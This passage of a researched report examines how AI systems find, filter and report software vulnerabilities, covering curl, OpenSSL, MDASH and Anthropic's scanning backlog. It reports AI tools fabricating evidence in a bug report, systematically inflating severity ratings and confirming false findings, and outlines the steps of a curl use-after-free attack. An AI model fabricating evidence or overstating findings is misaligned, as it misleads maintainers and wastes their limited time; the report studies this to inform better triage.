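All the reviewers had assumed that correct padding meant the system had recovered the real message key. This is true for the original message, but an altered copy with correct padding yields a wrong key. That key then fails a later integrity check, and from outside this failure looks the same as one caused by bad padding.

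If ten independent reviewers each passed 10% of false candidates, all ten would pass about one false candidate in 10 billion. This happened in a set of about 171, so their errors weren't independent. Agarwal then made the test in Stage C mandatory.

The outside model is meant to catch errors that models from one family share. In the search of libfuse, a library for building file systems, Codex found mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that the Claude agents had approved, and 3 bugs they had missed. But a reviewer from the same family can also catch a shared error. In wolfSSL, three agents read the same specification and all got the order of some bytes wrong, and a stronger Claude model that hadn't seen their reasoning noticed the mistake. Reviewing without seeing the earlier reasoning may matter as much as using a different model, and Agarwal's experiment can't separate the two effects.

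Reviewers also unanimously rejected a real flaw, an integer overflow in lcms2, because it seemed to need an input file of at least 174 MB and they could see no plausible way for an attacker to deliver one. Another agent, assigned to explore possible input dimensions, found a 4.8 KB file that triggered the overflow. The flaw is now CVE-2026-41254. The pipeline has no automatic way to recover from such a mistake, so Agarwal had to overrule the rejection.

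Critics with a veto can be expected to reject some real flaws. Stages A and B together use five critics. If each had a veto and wrongly refuted 10% of real flaws, independently of the others, 59% of real flaws would survive. Agarwal didn't measure recall, so the actual figure is unknown.

Other limits make it hard to say which parts of the method work. One person with experience in the field ran everything, and nobody has repeated it. Agarwal never removed a stage to see what difference it made. The method changed during the experiment, the targets varied in difficulty, and Agarwal was learning along the way. The OpenSSL case is good evidence that a test can correct a unanimous error, but the evidence that five critics are better than one is much weaker.

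### Filtering a scanner's alerts

*Sifting the Noise*, which tested agents on scanners' warnings, gives firmer numbers because its researchers knew or determined which alerts were false. One experiment used the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of them vulnerable. At least one of four scanners flagged 1,303 of the 1,325 programs without a vulnerability, or 98.3%. The best set-up, SWE-agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, cut this false-positive rate to 6.3%, while the same model without the agent's tools cut it to 23%. Tools didn't help every model, and DeepSeek Chat did best without them, at 11.2%.

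A second experiment, on 50 CodeQL alerts from real Java projects, shows how many real bugs a filter can discard. The researchers judged 31 alerts false and 19 real. The table compares three models in the same agent framework, OpenHands. The counts were calculated from the study's percentages, and those for GPT-5 cover 48 of the 50 alerts.

| Model | False alerts removed | Real alerts kept | Precision after filtering |
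|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 6 of 18 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 | 17 of 19 | 63% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 19 of 19 | 50% |

GPT-5 removed 93.3% of the false alerts, the highest share in the experiment, but it also wrongly dismissed 12 of the 18 real ones. The study reports this error rate as 25% because it counts the 12 as a share of all alerts, not just the real ones. A team that looked only at how many alerts were left would have thought GPT-5 was the best filter.

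The strongest result came from 50 CodeQL alerts in C and C++ projects, with fixes that postdated Claude Sonnet 4's training data. SWE-agent removed 21 of the 22 false alerts and only one of the 28 real ones. Without the agent, the model identified 8 of the 22 false alerts. Most of the gain came from following code across files over several steps, and giving the model more code at once did not produce the same gain. Two raters judged the alerts by reading the code, and they initially disagreed on 7 of the 50. A "real" alert also isn't always a vulnerability, since CodeQL's rules cover issues such as unused code.

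Filtering alerts is easier than filtering a model's own candidates, partly because a larger share of alerts are true to begin with. In the two real-world samples, between 38% and 56% of the alerts were true positives. If the filter with the best C and C++ result kept the same pass rates on a list with one true candidate for every 50 false ones, its precision would be only about 30%. With Claude Sonnet 4's pass rates from the Java table, precision would be about 5%.

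Scanner errors and model errors also have different origins. A scanner applies fixed rules and makes mistakes that a reader can often spot. In one OWASP program, the code stores an attacker's text under one label and a harmless value under another, and uses only the harmless one in a command. CodeQL and Semgrep both raised an alert because their rules didn't track the labels. A language model can see that the attacker's text never reaches the command. But when a model wrote the claim, a reviewing model with similar training may find the same wrong argument convincing. Agarwal makes this point too, and the OpenSSL case illustrates it.

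### Microsoft's MDASH

Microsoft combines both kinds of filter in a system codenamed MDASH. Tanium, a software company testing it, says it runs more than 100 specialized agents on several models. The system works in four main stages. It maps the code and the points where untrusted data can enter, scans for flaws, checks each finding against the code, and then tries to prove the finding with a working input.

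Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* breaks down where real flaws get lost, which few companies have published. MDASH scored 96.5% on CyberGym, counting any crash as a success even if it came from a different flaw. It failed 52 of the 1,507 tasks:

| Stage | Failures | What went wrong |
|---|---:|---|
| Scan | 8 | The system didn't find the intended flaw |
| Validate | 10 | It found the flaw but rejected it as a false positive |
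| Prove | 34 | It couldn't produce a working proof of concept |

The filters, not the search, accounted for 44 of the 52 failures. In one of them, the scan correctly reported a use-after-free but described it only as a risk if some cleanup code freed the memory. The validating agents found no code path that freed it and rejected the report. When Microsoft tried again with newer models, GPT-5.5 named the line and the function call that freed the memory, which gave the validating agents something specific to check. A vague report is harder to confirm even when it is right, so a better scan can reduce the number of real bugs that the filters reject.

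Many of the failures in the last stage involved complicated file formats such as fonts and video, where the program rejects a malformed input before reaching the flaw. In other cases, MDASH made the program crash on its own system but not on the benchmark's, because the two builds were different. A filter that requires a working proof would have discarded all 34 flaws.

These losses are small, at about 3% of the tasks. But every CyberGym task contains a bug and comes with a description of it, so the score doesn't measure how many false candidates the validation stage would let through in ordinary code.

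### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

A 2026 pilot applied MDASH to software whose bugs were not known in advance. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe how GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, turned thousands of raw findings into 99 private reports for six open-source projects. "Thousands" means at least 2,000, so at most about 5% of the findings became reports.

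The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) describes the steps in a Microsoft and GitHub trial on AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model did the first scan, and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab then checked findings by hand and worked out a fix for each confirmed problem before contacting the maintainers.

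The manual checks took about two days per project. If one person did them, the six projects took 12 working days, at about eight reports a day. If all seven researchers worked for two days on each project, the total was 84 working days, at slightly more than one report a day. Either way, the researchers could hardly have examined several hundred raw findings per project in any depth, so automatic filters probably removed most of them.

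By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached a released version. If a fix counts as acceptance, precision was at least 56%. The other 44 reports may include both rejected ones and valid ones not yet fixed. 商傳媒 does not report how many were rejected, so precision could be as high as 100%. It is also unclear how many of the discarded findings were false, duplicate or unimportant, or whether any were real vulnerabilities.

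Stöckli told Help Net Security that GitHub's Security Lab has a higher fix rate, 95%, for its own AI-assisted audits. A researcher validates every finding, decides whether it is important enough to report, and includes a proof of concept. The researchers also answer maintainers' questions and help write and test the fix, so the 95% reflects this help as well as the accuracy of the reports. The figure may also cover a longer period than the pilot, in which many reports had probably been open only a short time.

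In both programs, the finder's own staff handle most of the false positives. When the tool becomes a product, customers have to supply any further checks themselves. In December 2026, GitHub was offering MDASH to selected customers as Deep Scan, which adds its findings to the same list as CodeQL's alerts, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026). Tanium ran MDASH's findings through additional automated tests and a review by its security engineers before passing them to developers.

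## What curl's maintainers found in AI-written reports

In their pilot, Microsoft and GitHub had researchers check findings before contacting a maintainer. The curl project accepts reports from anyone, checked or not, and has kept an unusually detailed public record of them.

Besides the command-line tool, curl includes libcurl, a library that other programs use to transfer data. The project has about 180,000 lines of C code and an estimated thirty billion installations, including in phones and cars. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes regularly about its security reports. He explains in *curl 8.23.0* that the six people who judge the reports also make the project's main decisions and get no pay for this role. They can't turn away all AI-written reports because, as Stenberg argues in *ignore the slop*, some describe real vulnerabilities, and ignoring those would leave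 users exposed.

Most of the statistics come from Stenberg, who publishes rounded figures at irregular intervals. Because curl publishes reports after handling them, outsiders can check many of the verdicts.

### An invented report from 2025

*HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, by evilginx (2025), shows how convincing an invented report can look. HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, can carry several streams of data over one connection. In the supposed attack, a malicious server tells curl that streams 3 and 7 depend on each other. curl then calls the same function over and over and corrupts its own memory, which might let the attacker run code.

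The report comes with nearly everything a maintainer could ask for:

- a patch that adds the circular dependency to aioquic, an existing Python library for HTTP/3
- the code of the malicious server and a script that launches the attack
- commands for a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program, along with a crash in a function called ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame
- a processor register filled with the letter A, a classic sign that an attacker's data has overwritten memory
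- a rule for detecting the attack on a network, and advice on fixing the flaw

Stenberg (2026) notes in the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that the function does not exist and the crash does not happen. The debugger session and register contents given as evidence were made up.

The patch identifies two versions of a file as 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a. Real identifiers would look random, so this is one clue a maintainer could see without running anything. But the function's name begins like those in ngtcp2, a library that curl can use for HTTP/3, so a maintainer who didn't find the function in curl's own code would still have had to check ngtcp2.

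The topic was also plausible. A year later, curl's *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026) described a real use-after-free involving stream dependencies, though in the older HTTP/2.

Stenberg discussed the invented report in a talk at FOSDEM, an open-source conference. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) quotes him as saying he "wasted far too much time" on it. He thought the effort of writing reports used to keep their number down, and that AI removed that obstacle. curl also paid $500 to $10,000 per vulnerability, depending on severity, and he thought this was why reporters labelled everything critical.

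### The fall in valid reports

Stenberg estimated in the talk that about one in six security reports used to describe a real vulnerability, but that by early 2026 only about one in 20 or 30 did.

Invented reports explain only part of the low share of valid submissions. In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI slop and about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. Without the slop, the valid share would still have been only about 6%. The remaining 75% of all submissions were neither recognisable slop nor vulnerabilities. Stenberg suspected that AI had written many of these too, but could not tell immediately.

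These percentages are based on small numbers. curl was receiving about two reports a week, so it had received roughly 50 by early July, and 5% of 50 is two or three. If one in six had still been valid, curl would have had about eight valid reports. Chance could produce such a gap, but it is unlikely.

### Useful AI findings from the same months

While these reports were arriving, other people were using AI to find real flaws in curl. In August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team, which uses an AI agent to search for vulnerabilities, reported the flaw now known as CVE-2025-9086. Stenberg believes this was the first accurate security report to curl that involved AI, although he didn't know how much of the work people had done.

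In September, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 potential problems, mostly found with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. Two more lists followed, and AISLE's Fort sent some as well. By October the total had reached 809. In his *Daniel's week* email of October 17, 2025, Stenberg reported that the team had confirmed and fixed about 15% of them, or roughly 120.

The share of entries that led to fixes fell from roughly a quarter in the first list (about 50 fixes) to 12% in the remaining 600 or so entries (about 70 fixes). Stenberg noticed the diminishing returns and thought the easy fixes were mostly done.

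Stenberg praised these lists despite their 15% precision, while complaining bitterly about the reports on HackerOne. Many of the issues that led to no fix were minor points that the maintainers didn't think were worth changing, and few were completely false. The lists also described their entries as potential problems rather than critical vulnerabilities, and they came from two people who were willing to discuss them.

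One entry concerned code for Kerberos logins. If a piece of data from the server wasn't exactly four bytes long, a function returned early without releasing its memory. The mistake was more than a decade old. Another entry was about a comment that described one of a function's inputs as optional, although the function would crash without it. The maintainers corrected the comment. Stenberg observed that an outdated comment can also mislead such a tool into reporting a flaw that isn't there.

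*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that scans with ZeroPath, AISLE's system and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes by May 2026. Probably a dozen or more of the findings were vulnerabilities that received CVE numbers.

Even in the worst period, AI involvement did not reliably indicate whether a report was valid. The *Daniel's week* email of December 13, 2025 describes a week with six new reports, of which two were clearly slop and one was a real problem. All three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication had come from AI-powered tools.

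### Accurate reports in large numbers

curl ended its payments for reports at the start of February 2026 and briefly left HackerOne. When it returned in March, the reports had changed. In April, Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that slop was no longer a problem. Volume was about double the 2025 rate, and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to 15% or 16%, about the level of 2024. Nearly every report showed signs of AI use.

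Ending the payments may have helped, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. People from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. Better models are a likely cause. Invented reports haven't stopped entirely. The *Daniel's week* email of August 14, 2026 mentions a reporter whom curl banned because an AI had apparently misled him badly.

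Curl's maintainers had more reports to reject even though precision had risen. In April a new report arrived every 20 hours on average, according to the *Daniel's week* email of April 18, 2026. That is about eight a week, and if 15% or 16% were vulnerabilities, about seven were not. In the first half of 2025, curl received about two reports a week in total.

Many of the rejected reports described something that needed fixing. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a November 2026 post, Stenberg writes that an average of about 43% of reports earlier that year were "just a bug". Adding the confirmed vulnerabilities brings the share of reports that identified a flaw in curl to nearly 60%. The rest included duplicates, misunderstandings of documented behaviour and incorrect claims.

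Stenberg no longer calls these reports slop, because they are usually accurate, though far too long. They still take time to reject. Good reports can take longer than bad ones because the maintainers have to decide whether a real bug could hurt anyone.

### The Mythos scan

In May 2026, Stenberg received the results of a scan of 178,000 lines of curl's code with Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind the FreeBSD discovery. He had signed a contract for access to the model, but the access never came through, so someone else ran the scan and sent him the report.

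The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it LOW, the lowest of the project's four severity levels. Three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the team counted these as false positives. The fifth was an ordinary bug.

The report also covered about twenty bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities. Stenberg found these well explained, with hardly any false positives. The scan's precision was therefore 20% for vulnerabilities and much higher for the other bugs.

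According to the report's note on method, the AI rechecked every candidate by inspecting the source code. That can establish what a function does, but not whether the behaviour is a flaw when the answer is in the documentation, as it was for three of the five findings.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it was much better than earlier tools. But the scan is a weak basis for comparing models, because earlier tools had already removed hundreds of bugs, leaving fewer for Mythos. Stenberg also noted that the first tools had easier bugs to find.

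But there was more left to find. The *Daniel's week* email of June 12, 2026 counts 18 vulnerabilities awaiting the release that would include the Mythos finding. Most of them were probably in the code that Mythos had scanned. The same email describes a week-long review by an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI. One of the 22 issues from that review was a confirmed vulnerability, and the others were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives.

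A later scan that found nothing was no more conclusive. On August 24, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that AISLE found six vulnerabilities within days. Fort's company sells the system, but the *Daniel's week* email of September 5, 2026 also suggests that the scans had left vulnerabilities unfound. Most of the reports then in curl's queue came from AISLE, and the team already knew that some were true vulnerabilities.

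### A serious flaw found with OSS Scanner

On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in years, CVE-2026-92392. Tong had found it with OSS Scanner, Anthropic's new service for scanning important open-source projects. The flaw is a use-after-free, and an attack works like this:

1. A program uses curl to upload data to a malicious server over HTTP/2.
2. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a response and cancels the transfer, but leaves the connection open.
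3. curl ends the transfer but keeps a pointer to the record that describes it.
4. The program releases the record and tells curl to clean up. During the clean-up, curl follows the old pointer and receives more data from the server, which ends up in the memory that held the record.
5. The record had contained the address of a function. The server has now replaced that address, so it can make curl run the attacker's code.

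Stenberg considers a successful attack very difficult. The upload has to be around 135 KB, and the attacker needs to know how the victim's machine arranges its memory. A crash is the most likely result. The team rated the flaw HIGH instead of CRITICAL for this reason, but it was still the first HIGH in nearly three years. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg called both the report and its ready-made environment for reproducing the attack "awesome".

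### Forty-five findings from the same service

curl then joined the OSS Scanner programme. On November 5 it received an automated email announcing 45 vulnerabilities, one rated MEDIUM and 44 rated LOW. A further 23 findings were labelled as ordinary bugs, and the team had not yet assessed those when Stenberg published the results.

The maintainers confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, all of LOW severity, including the one that had been rated MEDIUM. They judged 36 to be plain bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining report recommended replacing curl's correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

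The table compares this batch with the Mythos findings and the reports curl received earlier in 2026. The shares in the last row are approximate because the vulnerability and bug figures come from different months.

| Source | Findings | Vulnerabilities | Plain bugs | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mythos, May | 5 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 11% | 80% | 9% |
| Other reports in 2026 | Hundreds | 15–16% | 43% | About 41% |

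Of OSS Scanner's 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified a flaw of some kind, a higher rate than the average reporter's. Its share of vulnerabilities was lower than average, but with only 45 findings that difference could be due to chance. Chance almost certainly doesn't explain its much larger share of plain bugs. Stenberg considered the reports high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. He wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained this trivial.

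A team would have a poor opinion of the service if it saw only the November batch, but a very good one if it saw only the September flaw. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because the November findings arrived all at once, while Tong submitted a single report and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many weaker candidates were set aside first.

### Right about the code, wrong about security

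The simplest cause of such errors is mistaking documented behaviour for a flaw. libcurl leaves some checks to the programs that use it, and its documentation warns programmers about the consequences. Code that behaves as documented isn't broken, even if the behaviour looks dangerous in isolation. Giving the model the documentation along with the code should be a relatively easy way to reduce these errors. In Nesbitt's experiment, a scanner given curl's security policy correctly classified a crash as an ordinary bug.

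Reports about unlikely combinations of features are harder to deal with. Stenberg describes a growing number in which an AI has put together a strange sequence of calls or options that makes curl misbehave, but that no real program is likely to use. libcurl has 312 options for configuring a transfer, which makes about 48,500 possible pairs and 5 million sets of three, before counting their values and order. An AI can keep finding real bugs in these combinations, but few of them matter.

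In other cases the misbehaviour occurs every time. A programmer who used that combination would notice the problem immediately and fix it, so the faulty program would probably never reach users.

Running a proof of concept doesn't solve this, because the proof of concept itself creates the unusual situation. OSS Scanner's findings came with programs to reproduce them, but only 11% were vulnerabilities.

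An attack that requires unlikely conditions can still be serious, as the September flaw shows. Its seriousness depends largely on who has to create those conditions. In the September attack, the victim's program only has to upload a file over HTTP/2, which curl uses by default for secure addresses if the server supports it. The malicious server does most of the rest. The odd combinations Stenberg complains about require the victim's own programmer to do something strange first.

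To judge whether a bug is a vulnerability, a model would need to know how people use curl, which the source code doesn't show. People usually report ordinary bugs that they have run into, while an AI often finds bugs that no user has experienced. In *a CVE dispute*, Stenberg (2026) explains that the maintainers don't know how people use curl either, so they rate severity from curl's point of view. He acknowledges that human reporters also struggle to tell bugs from vulnerabilities. By October 2026 he could no longer compare human reporters with AI, because all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent.

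### Where curl draws the line

curl normally stops a website from setting a cookie for a whole group of unrelated sites, such as everything under "co.uk". But internet addresses still work with a dot at the end, as in "example.co.uk.", and a dot there defeated the check. The maintainers treated this as a vulnerability, CVE-2026-8924.

The other bug involved names that start with a dot, such as ".example.com". With some encryption libraries, curl would accept a security certificate for such a name when it should have refused. But the internet's naming system doesn't allow these names, so someone would have to add the name to the victim's machine or network by hand, and an attacker would also need to run a server with a matching certificate. The maintainers fixed the bug in December 2025 but judged the risk "lower than LOW" and did not assign a CVE number.

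The reporter appealed to MITRE, which oversees curl's numbering decisions. MITRE asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June 2026, received much the same answer each time, and sided with curl on June 24. It was the first such dispute since curl began assigning its own numbers, and curl had published 57 vulnerabilities in that time.

Stenberg opposes giving such bugs CVE numbers mainly because of the work it creates for everyone else. curl has billions of installations, so security teams around the world have to run checks and updates after each new CVE. This is a reasonable concern, but curl's maintainers also save themselves work when they reject a claim, since each vulnerability needs its own advisory. One ruling in their favour is some reassurance about their judgment, but it is little evidence about hundreds of other decisions.

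The maintainers' own view of what counts as a vulnerability can also change. In April 2026 they confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then decided it was just a bug. In June they classified the HTTP/2 stream-dependency flaw as a vulnerability, even though triggering it requires a program to use "extremely rarely used" options. By November they had deliberately raised the requirements for a LOW severity rating, and might well have classified the same flaw as a bug.

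The higher threshold for vulnerabilities makes the confirmed share hard to compare over time. If the maintainers had accepted two more of OSS Scanner's 36 plain bugs as vulnerabilities under the earlier standard, its confirmed share would have been 15.6%, in line with other reports that year. Even with the higher threshold, Stenberg counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026 by about the end of November.

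The combined share of vulnerabilities and plain bugs is a steadier measure of whether the AI understood the code, because reclassifying a finding from one to the other doesn't change the total. This share was about 91% for OSS Scanner and nearly 60% for other reports in 2026. Neither figure measures how many of the flaws an attacker would have used.

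## What triage costs and why backlogs grow

curl's security team needed several hours to establish that one of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in the Mythos report was real. Those hours are part of the cost of finding that vulnerability, although the model's fees don't include them.

### The cost of one valid finding

If each report takes h hours to triage and an hour of a reviewer's time costs w, then n reports cost n × h × w. Only a share p of them, the precision, are valid. Dividing the total by the n × p valid reports gives the triage cost of each, and adding the cost of the search gives:

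cost per valid finding = search cost per valid finding + (triage hours × hourly wage) / precision

The table assumes that triage takes 2 hours per report and costs $75 an hour. Both numbers are illustrative, since hardly anyone publishes triage times. The precision figures come from DeepBinary (74%), the OSS Scanner batch that curl received in November (11%) and the earlier example of a search through 10,000 functions (2%).

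| Precision | Reports per valid finding | Triage hours | Triage cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 74% | 1.4 | 2.7 | $203 |
| 11% | 9.1 | 18 | $1,364 |
| 2% | 50 | 100 | $7,500 |

Model fees in DeepBinary were $105 per unique bug, so at these rates triage would cost about twice as much as the search. At 2% precision, triage alone would cost $7,500 per valid finding.

The table also gives a rough idea of what a filter is worth. Raising precision from 11% to 74% saves $1,161 per valid finding, which could pay for a lot of automated checking like that done by Microsoft's MDASH. But the finder pays for the checks, while the maintainers usually do the triage. A finder who skips the checks saves money but leaves the maintainers with triage work that costs more than the checks and is often unpaid.

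### The $315 scan

Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* gives a widely quoted example. The company had Claude Sonnet 4.6 scan a business application of 1.8 million lines, mostly in Java. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 in model fees and returned 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them rated high severity. Contrast assumed that an engineer costing $72 an hour would need 30 minutes for each finding. At that rate, going through them all would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times the model fees.

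The $128,000 is an estimate of what triaging every finding would cost, and Contrast acknowledges that many may not be worth triaging. Reading only the 1,000 high-severity findings would cost $36,000, still more than 100 times the fees, and this approach depends on the scanner's severity ratings being right. The scanner rated one supposed SQL injection critical even though the inserted text was a constant written into the program, which no attacker could change.

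Contrast describes the vast majority of the findings as noise but doesn't say how many were valid, so the cost per valid finding is unknown. It would be about $360 at 10% precision and $3,600 at 1%. Contrast sells software that monitors applications while they run, and its article concludes that companies need more of this monitoring.

A smaller test in the same article allows a better comparison. Contrast ran three scanners on a 50,000-line application: the simple set-up from the large scan, a set-up with several specialized agents on the same model, and Anthropic's Claude Security. The table adds triage costs at Contrast's rate of $36 per finding.

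| Scanner | Findings | Model fees | Triage | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple | 36 | $3 | $1,296 | $1,299 |
| Specialized agents | 8 | $50 | $288 | $338 |
| Claude Security | 19 | $236 | $684 | $920 |

The scanner with the lowest fees had the highest total cost. It also missed the two clearest real vulnerabilities, both access-control flaws, which the other two scanners found. These results fit poorly with Contrast's claim that better AI merely moves the cost around. Contrast based this claim on the large application, where it estimated that the specialized agents would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in fees, but it never completed that scan. At the small application's fee per line, the scan would have cost about $1,800. Long programs can cost more per line, but a gap that wide needs a full scan to confirm it.

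Contrast also tried to have AI do the triage. Claude reviewed 523 of its own findings, confirmed 1.1% and marked 73% as needing more analysis. A panel of three models from different companies confirmed 14.9% and left 57% undecided. Engineers would still have had to read both the confirmed and the undecided findings, about 72% of the total. When they checked the panel's results, half of the findings that had passed were false.

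### When a queue grows

A backlog grows whenever the number of reports arriving in a month, multiplied by the hours each one takes, exceeds the hours maintainers have available. Cost per finding doesn't determine whether they can keep up.

OpenSSL's security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70, the project's executive director says in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Suppose, for illustration, that each message took two hours and the team had 60 hours a month. Nine messages would take 18 hours, but 70 would take 140. The team would get through 30 of them, and the backlog would grow by 40 a month. Any team with a fixed amount of time has such a limit.

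If the number of reports stayed the same, perfect precision would add work, because maintainers would have more valid bugs to fix. If each report takes two hours to triage and each fix takes six, 70 reports a month would take 182 hours at 10% precision and 560 at 100%. The extra hours would make the software safer, but the backlog would grow faster.

OpenSSL's precision is well below that. The project received a little over 400 vulnerability reports in 12 months, about 34 a month, and 43 of the reports led to a published CVE. The other nine in ten each took about as much expert time, and sometimes more, because it's often harder to show that a flaw can't be exploited than to show that it can.

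Good reports to curl can take longer to judge than bad ones, and Stenberg puts the work at "hours to days per issue". The extra time can cancel out a gain in precision. If maintainers spend 20 minutes on each crude report and 5% are valid, triage at $75 an hour costs $500 per valid report. If precision then triples to 15%, much as it did at curl, but each report takes three hours, the cost rises to $1,500.

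Clearing a backlog takes spare hours, which are hard to find. OpenSSL's public issue tracker is an example. It is separate from the project's security address and also holds feature requests and documentation tasks. According to Arab 48's *اكتشاف الثغرات أسرع من إصلاحها* (2026), which draws on reporting by Axios, the project closed about 500 old issues at once in October 2025. Many concerned unsupported versions or problems that nobody could reproduce. Two engineers then joined with outside funding, and the project closed or completed another 1,188 issues within a year. New issues still outnumbered closed ones in most of the recent months. OpenSSL attributes part of the increase to AI tools.

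The same maintainers also review proposed code changes. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of these changes were low quality or AI-generated, rising to close to a third on projects with more than 50 contributors. The maintainers' main worry was burnout.

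Companies have started to pay for more triage and repair work. Infosecurity Magazine counts at least five industry programs announced within about two months in 2026. IBM and Red Hat say they are putting $5 billion and 20,000 engineers into Lightwell, which triages and fixes flaws in the open-source packages its corporate customers use. The Linux Foundation's Akrites plans a shared team to handle vulnerabilities for many projects. It's too early to tell how much of this work will relieve volunteer maintainers, who still have to review fixes that other people write.

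### Anthropic's scan of open-source software

The largest public record of a backlog comes from Anthropic, which has used Claude Mythos Preview and other models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Usually, a model produces candidates, and one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce each candidate it receives, judges whether it is real and rates its severity. The firm then writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends some candidates to maintainers without this review, for example when the maintainers ask for them.

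The table compares counts for May 22, 2026, from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), with counts for November 2 from an Anthropic dashboard (2026).

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
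| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Applying the 90.8% to all 23,019 candidates would be a mistake. Echo, a software supply company that compiled the May figures, warned that the 1,900 were unlikely to be a random sample, and Anthropic's numbers support this. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 candidates that Mythos rated high or critical, and the outside firms had done nearly all of those reviews. So about nine in ten of the reviewed candidates had a high or critical rating, compared with 27% of all candidates. The outside firms had reviewed only about 150 of the nearly 17,000 candidates with lower ratings. It is unclear how Anthropic chose among the high and critical ones.

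"Valid" here also includes duplicates of flaws already reported, and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix because they fall outside the project's threat model or affect code that attackers can't normally reach. Many of those would count as ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities at curl. The rate is therefore closer to the share of reports that identify any flaw than to the share that identify a vulnerability.

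Reviewers confirmed Mythos's severity ratings less often than they confirmed that its findings were real. They agreed that 62% of the 1,752 findings were high or critical. Help Net Security reports that Mythos overstated the severity of 13 of the first 27 findings to receive CVE numbers and understated the severity of one. Mythos rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program for running long tasks, as critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Inflated ratings add to the work of triage because maintainers use them to decide what to read first.

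Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, questioned the high validity rate in September. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he counted 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings in Anthropic's public ledger and only 202 fixed ones. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because a finding may also be withdrawn when someone edits its details and gives it a new entry (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more convincing. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

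In the newer counts, the backlog grew at almost every step. Between May and November, the models added about 2,800 candidates a month, while the outside firms reviewed about 830. The number of candidates without outside review rose from 21,119 to 31,590. At the same pace, the firms would need about three years to review them all, even if the models found nothing more. At two hours each, the reviews would take about 63,000 hours.

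The backlog of validated findings is growing too. Not counting reports that skipped outside review, maintainers had received only 467 of the 1,726 valid findings by May, and 1,862 of 6,009 by November. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates or already fixed, but Anthropic confirms that many real bugs are waiting because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them.

Patching, the last step, is the slowest. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy is to send reports at a pace maintainers can handle. Even so, the share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% in May to 71% in November, although maintainers had had less time to answer some of the newer reports.

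In June the security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious and objected, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that Anthropic was asking for trust without releasing the details. Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number: most reports were still within the usual 90 days before disclosure, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason no longer explains much, because even if all 629 patches known by November were for flaws reported by May, about 60% of the reports made by May would still have no known patch. The true share could be lower if many of those reports were duplicates that Anthropic has since removed from its totals.

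A report without a patch could be false, unimportant or still in the queue. Anthropic warns that some of the 3,225 reports sent without outside review may be false positives.

### Patch the Planet

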